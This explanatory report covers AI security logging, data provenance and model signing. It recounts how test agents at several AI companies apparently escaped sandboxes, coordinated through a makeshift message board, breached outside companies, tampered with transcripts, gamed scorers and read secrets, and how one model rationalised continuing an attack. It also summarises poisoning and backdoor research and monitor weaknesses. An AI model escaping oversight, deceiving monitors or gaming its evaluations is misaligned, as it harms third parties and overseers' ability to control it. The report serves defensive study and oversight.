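The IETF framework leaves the retention period to each organisation, though the law may set a minimum. The Ding case suggests that a year is too short for logs of access to valuable files. Google searched Ding's history nineteen months after the uploads began, so a log kept for only twelve months would have lost the first seven months of the theft. For a model's logs, a sensible minimum is as long as anyone still uses the model or builds on it, since a backdoor may be discovered years after training.

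The basic entries need little storage. At 512 bytes each, a billion would take up about 512 gigabytes, roughly the size of one of the invented model's four files. The attached contents, such as prompts and command outputs, are larger and more private, but a developer can delete them sooner without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that erases the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps their hashes and the decisions made, and logs the erasure as a new event. The chain still passes its checks, although nobody can read the deleted text again.

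Staff have good reason to object to this logging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. The company wants central records of all its critical development activities and plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Such records could also show managers which employees work slowly or have raised awkward safety concerns. In the dispute over the 300 attempts, the log that could prove the former employee right could also help the company identify whoever leaked the test results.

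A developer can reduce this danger by logging what people do to weights, data, code and tests, but not their keystrokes or private messages. It can use staff numbers instead of names, as entry 5 does with engineer 212, and have another department hold the list that matches numbers to names. A search for one person's activity could require approval from both departments and be logged itself. These limits slow down urgent investigations.

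The logs would also help an intruder, who could learn from entry 5 that a copy of file 2 is on laptop 17. The IETF framework advises against logging complete access tokens, the digital passes that let a program into a system, because a thief could use them. An identifier or hash is enough to connect the events. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check the claim and have its own limits on access and retention.

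Encryption lets the developer divide access further. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. The auditor can also use the hashes to confirm that the developer has not changed the text. However, the system derives all the keys in a batch from a single key, so a thief or a court that obtains that key can read the whole batch. Selective access also lets a dishonest developer hide bad entries, so the auditor should choose which ones to open.

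## What the logs showed in the test-environment breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's systems had been recording the agents' unusual behaviour since April, and some staff noticed it more than six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

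The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Most ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

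### From the first signs to the break-in

On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent needed a file and left a note asking for it in a software package store that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. The store kept the notes, so OpenAI could later reconstruct how the board grew.

Staff first saw the activity around 26 May, when an internal team noticed an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not explain what the team did next, but it acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI has since noted that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, which may be why the team's observation apparently never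 reached anyone responsible for acting on it.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package store. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged them scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The responders had most of the important facts two weeks before the break-in, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI gives no reason for this. The staff may have thought hacking was normal during a hacking test, but the activity was not harmless just because it came from one.

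The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents sent the store so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised account and altered settings, and concluded that someone or something had taken administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials, removed a login that many workloads had shared, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. These were sensible repairs to a compromised server, but OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July without addressing why the agents had been working together. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by the afternoon.

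On 11 July, they extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers and then began running their own code there. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account lists no internal alert between 5 July and 19 July.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, and that its forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

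At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with such credentials may also be able to interfere with the monitoring.

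OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, by comparing its evidence with Hugging Face's. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. Neither company had recognised the attacker from its own records alone.

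OpenAI later searched the written reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. In one training run for the research model, agents had increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment and were sometimes rewarded for it. This evidence existed before the July test began, but OpenAI recognised the pattern only during the later search.

### What three outsiders could establish in six days

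OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The material was about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and 1.2 million message-board entries, which broke down into more than 70,000 messages and files.

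Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The logs leave little doubt that the attack happened, but reports differ on its purpose. The transcripts included the reasoning each agent wrote before acting, and the researchers concluded from it that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report instead describes agents looking for solutions to copy.

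To check how complete the records were, the researchers also chose 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant board activity. The transcripts captured only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself, partly because restarts of the agents' environments had erased parts of the record. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

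Agents had also tampered with the recorded use of their tools in at least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7 per cent. In one case, the recorded output of a command that should have printed "REAL" was "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious experiments aimed at fooling the automated scorer, but could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The companies' monitors may read a different record from the transcripts the researchers received, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

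The team's understanding also depended on which transcripts OpenAI supplied. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it supplied 1,196 from agents that had interacted with the main board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller set. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, which would have ended before the team saw those transcripts.

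Three people could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When one of those agents submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, their summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

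OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first sightings in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were also out of scope. The outside investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI's report is the main public evidence on that question.

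Jackson and Ford object that the company chose both its investigators and what they saw, a problem of auditor independence. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. State officials may be able to demand more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

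### How Anthropic found what its first search missed

Anthropic found its own cases by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open in test environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company.

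In the most serious case, a model gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before the public software registry automatically removed it. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

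Anthropic's AI-assisted search had also missed a set of transcripts, including a breach from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for a separate METR investigation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of the fourth case to 9 September. Anthropic could find the January breach only because it had kept the transcripts, and a complete list of tests with internet access would have let its first search find it.

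Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It then reran parts of one transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still tended to continue the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its beliefs.

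### What Meta and Google disclosed

Meta's case became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with a breach by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. Meta confirmed an incident to Fortune (2026) and promised a full retrospective. Irregular, which had also built this test environment, told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026).

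Meta's public statements left out much of what outsiders would need to assess its monitoring. ComplexDiscovery noted in August that the company had not released a full incident report or confirmed the claim that its model altered the victim's systems. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August questioning whether the company could detect unusual behaviour in real time. Meta's early statements did not make clear whether it learned of the breach from an alarm, a later search or a warning from Irregular.

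Google knew of three similar cases by July but disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, as Willison (2026) recounts. Google justified this by saying that its model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. If a company alone decides which breaches are serious enough to report, outsiders may not hear about a breach even when it appears in the company's records.

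### Monitoring the places where breaches happen

OpenAI and Anthropic already monitored some of their agents, but coverage was weak where these breaches happened. OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that write code for its staff, not of models in research tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

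Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. A company that reviewed a random 1 per cent of its runs would have about a 7 per cent chance of including any of those seven. A 10 per cent sample would raise the chance to about 52 per cent, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of reasoning and actions to training runs and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It is also adding traps designed to reveal intruders and more sensors on its machines. It wants the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

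The rule for responding to an alert may matter more. OpenAI expects the teams paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the store, so this rule would probably have stopped the test. OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and who may order a shutdown. Some tools are still in development, including one to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

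OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but the company made this assessment after it knew what to look for. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had incomplete coverage on 21 July.

### Why most alerts are false

Wider coverage also produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. If its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will flag nine harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones each day.

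| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless sessions. At ten minutes per alert, checking the day's alerts takes about 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Under a rule like OpenAI's, any shortage of reviewers would also cause many unnecessary pauses, which would put pressure on reviewers to dismiss alerts quickly. Anthropic has seen a related problem in its checks of training environments, where human reviewers dismissed some accurate warnings as false positives.

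Hacking tests make the problem worse because legitimate activity looks like an attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that real incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that most existing monitoring tools also flag the permitted hacking. If one simulation in 10,000 has a real incident, a tool that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of simulations produces about ten false alerts for each real incident, and one that wrongly flags 5 per cent produces about 500.

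A second check can reduce the load. In the earlier example, suppose a slower review retains 90 per cent of the true alerts and clears 99 per cent of the false ones. Each day, staff would then receive about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones, and one more harmful session would go undetected. These figures hold only if the second check does not repeat the first one's errors.

Anthropic found a case where that assumption could fail. When it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Two such monitors could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic now asks outside testers to monitor network activity as well, which shows connections to real servers regardless of what the model writes.

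## Tracking where training data comes from

An activity log can show that a model ran a harmful command, but not whether it learned to do so from a document that someone planted in its training data. Investigators who suspect this need a provenance record that covers every part of the data and every model trained on it. This record works well against changes made after the developer collected the data, but much less well against data that was harmful from the start.

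### A record for the eight-part dataset

The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, wants records to cover eight areas. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists them as source, lineage (what has happened to the data over time), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. For security, the developer also needs a hash of every version of each part and a signature from whoever made the change. The record for part 7, which the invented developer bought from a supplier, might look like this:

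| Field | Part 7 |
|---|---|
| Source | Supplier's collection of technical forums, contract 31 |
| Date | Collected June to November, delivered 14 January |
| Collector | The supplier |
| Licence | Commercial training allowed, no resale |
| Kind of text | Written by people, according to the supplier |
| Revision 1 | As delivered; hash beginning 51be; signed by the supplier |
| Revision 2 | 16 January: duplicates removed with filter 2.4; hash beginning e07a; signed by engineer 167 |
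| Revision 3 | 20 January: personal details removed with filter 1.9; hash beginning 3d92; signed by engineer 140 |
| Used in | Main training run, from 1 February |

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it add a signature. It also recommends keeping a ledger in which staff can add entries but not remove them.

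When the developer launches the training run on 1 February, the training system recomputes the hash of every part. Seven hashes match their records, but the hash of part 7 begins with a84f instead of 3d92, so its contents have changed since 20 January. NSA advises developers to abort the run then and audit the whole database. Staff can compare part 7 with a backup of revision 3 to find the changed documents, and a hash tree like the one for activity logs would help them find those documents faster. The cause may be harmless, such as a program that saved the same text in a different format.

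Suppose instead that nobody checks the hashes until June and that, according to the activity log, the data changed on 9 February, eight days into the run. By June the developer has built three more models and has to work out which ones the altered data could have affected.

| Model | What went into it | Re-examine? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from before 9 February | Unaltered data | No |
| Later checkpoints and the final model | Possibly the altered part 7 | Yes |
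| Search model | Parts 1 to 6 only | No |
| Coding model | The final model, trained further on new code | Yes |
| Customer-service model | Text that the final model wrote | Yes |

The coding and customer-service models were not trained on part 7 itself, so a search for models trained on it would miss them. The record therefore has to link each model to the earlier models it depends on, as well as to data. Some tools already keep part of this information. *SetGo* (2026) manages scientific datasets and links each one to the models trained on it. Researchers can follow these links in either direction. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed data records that point to the training settings and the finished system.

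### The NSA and CISA guidance of May 2025

The NSA issued its guidance with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, including defence contractors, but much of it also applies to developers. It covers three risks.

One risk is the data supply chain, since data from someone else may be wrong or poisoned, and so may a model that someone else trained on such data. The agencies want buyers to inspect data before accepting it, sign it on arrival, and consider requiring suppliers to certify that the data contains no material known to be compromised. Dataset publishers should attach a hash to each item, and anyone who downloads an item should discard it if the hash does not match.

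Another risk is maliciously modified data. The agencies recommend filtering data before every round of training and using programs that look for statistically unusual items. Under the same heading, they include some problems that can occur without an attacker, such as missing descriptions, unrepresentative samples and duplicates.

The remaining risk is drift, in which the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. For example, another system that sends it distances might switch from miles to kilometres. The remedy is to monitor inputs and outputs and retrain the model when necessary. Drift matters more to a hospital or a bank than to a frontier developer that replaces its models every few months.

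The guidance also recommends sensible general protections, including encryption, access controls, secure deletion and signatures that can withstand future quantum computers. Later experiments cast doubt on two pieces of its advice about poisoning. The agencies suggest treating slow changes in performance as probable drift and abrupt ones as a sign of tampering, but a backdoor may cause neither, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them.

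### How much planted data an attack needs

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to poison a very large dataset. This had seemed impractical because an attacker could not know which web pages a developer would collect. One way is to buy expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, so anyone who buys an expired domain can put different images at the listed addresses. For $60, the researchers could have replaced 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of each of the ten datasets they studied.

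Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes regular snapshots and copies its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it is copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after moderators reversed it on the site. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or delaying new edits. For image datasets, they suggested attaching hashes to the lists of images, and six of the ten datasets adopted these checks. The checks reject any altered image, including those a website has only resized or re-encoded, so developers lose some good data.

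In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute investigated how much poisoned text it takes to corrupt a language model. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount for a large model. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

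The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset. Using up to 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

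These results weaken the case for diluting poison with clean data. In another experiment, though, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor slowly faded when they continued training on clean text after the poison. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a more useful attack might need more poisoned documents.

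A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from initial training to a working agent. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and kept all the later training data clean. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5 per cent.

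The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer that watched only for falling performance would have noticed nothing. Cruder attacks are easier to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's general quality declines in a regular way as the share of corrupted text rises, but they corrupted much more of the text than a backdoor requires.

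Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments. In a single run with the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Together, the experiments do not show that 250 documents can reliably take over a finished agent.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would work for comments posted on ordinary websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of what remained passed an open-source set of quality filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13 per cent, so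 an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But their planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiments averaged about 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 comments might well have a weaker effect.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion weights) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The remaining effect was smaller in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams planted different behaviours, and clean conversations may correct a general preference more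 easily than a response to one specific trigger. Because the results conflict and both teams used models far smaller than those of frontier developers, the risk at frontier scale is uncertain.

It is also unclear how often anyone poisons training data outside a laboratory. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, says attackers are already poisoning training data but names no victims.

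### Data that was harmful when collected

Suppose someone plants comments on web pages in August, and the example developer collects those pages for part 3 in September. The record gives the right addresses and dates, and the hash matches at every check, but the model still learns from the comments. NCSC-NZ acknowledges this limit of hashes and signatures. In the case of the expired domains, by contrast, a developer could detect the replaced images if the publisher hashed the originals. NSA acknowledges that freshly crawled web pages have no trusted original to compare with.

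The record can still help if someone later discovers the planted comments. The developer can search it for the affected websites and dates, find them in part 3 and list every model trained on that part. This works only if the record gives the address and collection time of each page. If the entry for part 3 said only "web text, September", staff would have to search the whole part for comments that may look ordinary.

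Developers can also use provenance to avoid risky sources. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new user posts. These measures would also discard many honest comments. The NSA suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only when it appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who controls a few domains, but not one who posts the same claim on thousands of sites.

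NCSC-NZ recommends keeping new deliveries of purchased data, such as parts 7 and 8, on isolated systems until automated tests have scanned them. A scan may miss poison written as ordinary prose, which Hu and colleagues found more effective than the conspicuous conversation transcripts used in earlier attacks. In that case, the supplier's identity may be better evidence of whether the data is safe than the text itself, though a reputable supplier can also pass on poison unknowingly.

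### Missing and wrong licences

Provenance records are often poor even when there is no attacker. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. Working with legal experts, the team traced the datasets to their original creators and looked for a licence covering the data itself, because a licence next to a dataset may apply only to the accompanying code.

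More than 70 per cent of the datasets had no specified licence on the hosting sites, and the audit reduced that share to 30 per cent. Of the licences the team checked on Hugging Face, 66 per cent were labelled with a different category of permitted use from the one the author had chosen, often a more permissive one. A developer that relied on the site's label could therefore have used research-only data in a commercial product. The audit covered fine-tuning datasets, which are small and comparatively well documented, so it does not measure the problem in the much larger body of web text. It also recorded the licences that authors reported, without assessing whether a court would enforce them.

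Mahari and colleagues blame repeated repackaging. One group collects the text, another combines it with other datasets, and a third uploads the result under a new licence. At each step, someone can also lose details that a security investigator would need: the collection date, the list of filters and the name of the original collector.

Newer formats can carry these details with the data. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, released version 1.1 of its Croissant format, which can record the sources, processing steps and people or programs behind a dataset, a file or a single record. Common Crawl has adopted it. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, requires a Croissant file with every dataset submitted to its track for datasets and evaluations, and the file must now include information about responsible use. The standards body OASIS published a draft of another format in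 May 2026 (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

A common format makes records easier to combine and search, but it does not make them accurate. Hugging Face already had a licence field when the 2023 audit found many wrong entries. Somebody still has to trace the data to its author, and the person uploading a repackaged dataset has little reason to spend hours on it.

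### Web text and AI-generated text

A web address is weak evidence of who wrote a text. It identifies the site, but the words may have been written by an anonymous commenter or copied from another site. The page may also change later, or the site may pass to a new owner. A useful record therefore includes the collection time and a hash of the text as the developer received it, which at least establish what text the model could have been trained on.

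Records for AI-written text need more fields, including the model and version that generated it, the instructions given to the model and any source documents. Without these, the hypothetical developer would not know that its customer-service model depended on the altered part 7. A supplier can also sell generated text as human writing, as might have happened with part 7, and the supplier's signature on the record would not reveal this.

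Developers often have a model rewrite web pages to produce cleaner training text. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The rewritten pages have new wording and hashes, so a search for the original sentence or hash would miss them. The developer needs a record linking every rewritten page to its source.

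Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, adds a legal problem. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder. Its makers licensed it for commercial use, although they had trained it on data from OpenAI's models that was not for commercial use. Anyone who builds on such a model may face the same problem without having seen the data. Mahari and colleagues leave open whether OpenAI output makes a dataset unusable for business. Developers need to know whether a dataset contains such output before they train on it, because removing the dataset's influence afterwards is difficult and expensive.

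When records are missing, AI can try to work out the likely source of a text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that such guesses may be invented or biased towards what the investigator expects. These guesses can suggest where to look, but the developer should not record them as facts.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

Developers object that publishing full provenance records would help competitors. The choice of sources, suppliers and filters affects how good a model is, and a rival could copy those choices from the record without paying for the experiments behind them. Disclosure also makes lawsuits more likely. Mahari and colleagues found that developers were disclosing less about their training sources, partly because of growing copyright scrutiny. Avoiding lawsuits is a less sympathetic reason for withholding records than protecting trade secrets, since it may shield a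 developer from people with a legitimate claim.

Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their exact data sources and filters, which an attacker could use to prepare poisoned text that will pass the filters. They have not measured how much this would help an attacker. But openness also lets outsiders find poisoned data that the developer missed.

A developer can keep a complete record without publishing it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) calls this approach binding rather than exposure. The developer links a model to identifiers and hashes of the exact data versions but keeps the data private. The invented developer could publish eight hashes and a short description of each part, and show the contracts and filters only to an auditor. It should not publish a hash for every document, because anyone with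 an exact copy of a book or article could then test whether it was in the data.

As with the root of an activity log, someone with access would still have to check the eight hashes. Researchers are developing cryptographic ways to prove facts about a dataset without showing it. But even plain hashes limit what a dishonest developer can do later. If an author sues over part 5 and a court orders the developer to produce it, the developer cannot hand over a cleaned-up version undetected, because its hash would not match.

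## Tracking where models come from: signatures, build records and bills of materials

A customer who downloads the invented developer's model wants to know whether its four files are the ones the safety team tested. A signature can show that the developer approved these files and that nobody has changed them since. The customer also needs a build record to find out how the developer made the files, and a bill of materials to find out what went into them.

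### Signing the four files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. For the invented model, the steps are:

1. The developer computes a hash of each of the four files.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
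3. It signs the manifest.
4. It publishes the manifest and signature in a small separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the customer checks the signature, recomputes the four hashes and compares them with the manifest.

Suppose an intruder breaks into the download server and replaces file 3 with a doctored version. The customer then finds the following (the table gives only the start of each hash):

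| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the customer computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7d10 | 7d10 |
| 2 | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| 3 | b2e8 | 66c9 |
| 4 | 05fa | 05fa |

File 3 does not match, so the customer should not load the model. If the intruder also changes b2e8 to 66c9 in the manifest, the developer's signature no longer matches it. The intruder could sign the new manifest with a different key, but that valid signature would come from the wrong signer. Customers therefore have to specify whose signature they expect, because accepting every valid signature gives no protection from this attack.

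The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends the OpenSSF format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises signing a single manifest instead of signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine an old, validly signed version of one file with the current versions of the others. A single manifest prevents this, lets computers hash the files in parallel, and lets a customer who needs only some of the files check just those.

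The manifest has to include the small files as well as the weights. Models often come with templates, text files that determine how software presents a user's message to the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a developer signs the weights but not the templates, because the attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, and checking all of it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

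### Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign malicious files in the developer's name. OpenAI faced a similar risk on 31 March 2026, when the automated process that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious update to a software library. According to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), hackers could have taken a certificate that would make fake OpenAI apps look legitimate, though OpenAI had seen no sign that they did.

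Sigstore, an open-source signing system, lets developers sign software without keeping a key for years. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The training program proves its identity with a token from a login provider, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, similar to the logs of website certificates described earlier. The customer also receives proof that the log contains the entry, which they can use to check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

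The developer can watch the log for signatures it did not authorise. A rogue insider's signature would still pass a customer's check, though, and customers may load the model before anybody at the company notices the log entry. Sigstore's announcement therefore goes too far in claiming that this monitoring stops an insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. A developer that does not want to reveal when it signs an unreleased model can run Sigstore privately, but then outsiders cannot watch the log.

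### Build records

Signing does not detect earlier changes to model files, so CoSAI recommends signing the files as soon as training produces them and again at publication. If an insider alters a file in between, the two signed manifests will differ.

To describe how the files came into being, the developer needs a build record. The usual framework for these is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which an industry group wrote for ordinary software. The record identifies the system that did the build, the process it followed and the main inputs. For the invented model, it might look like this:

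| Field | Final model |
|---|---|
| Build system | Training platform 2 |
| Process | Training script 5.3, 1 February to 28 April |
| Inputs | Dataset parts 1 to 8, with their hashes |
| Output | Files 1 to 4, with their hashes |
| Signed by | Training platform 2 |

A customer who expected eight dataset parts and found nine would know to ask about the extra one. How far the customer can trust the record depends on its SLSA level. At level 1, a record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, the build platform creates and signs the record, which protects against changes made after the build. At level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep its signing secrets away from the code it is running, which protects against tampering during the build.

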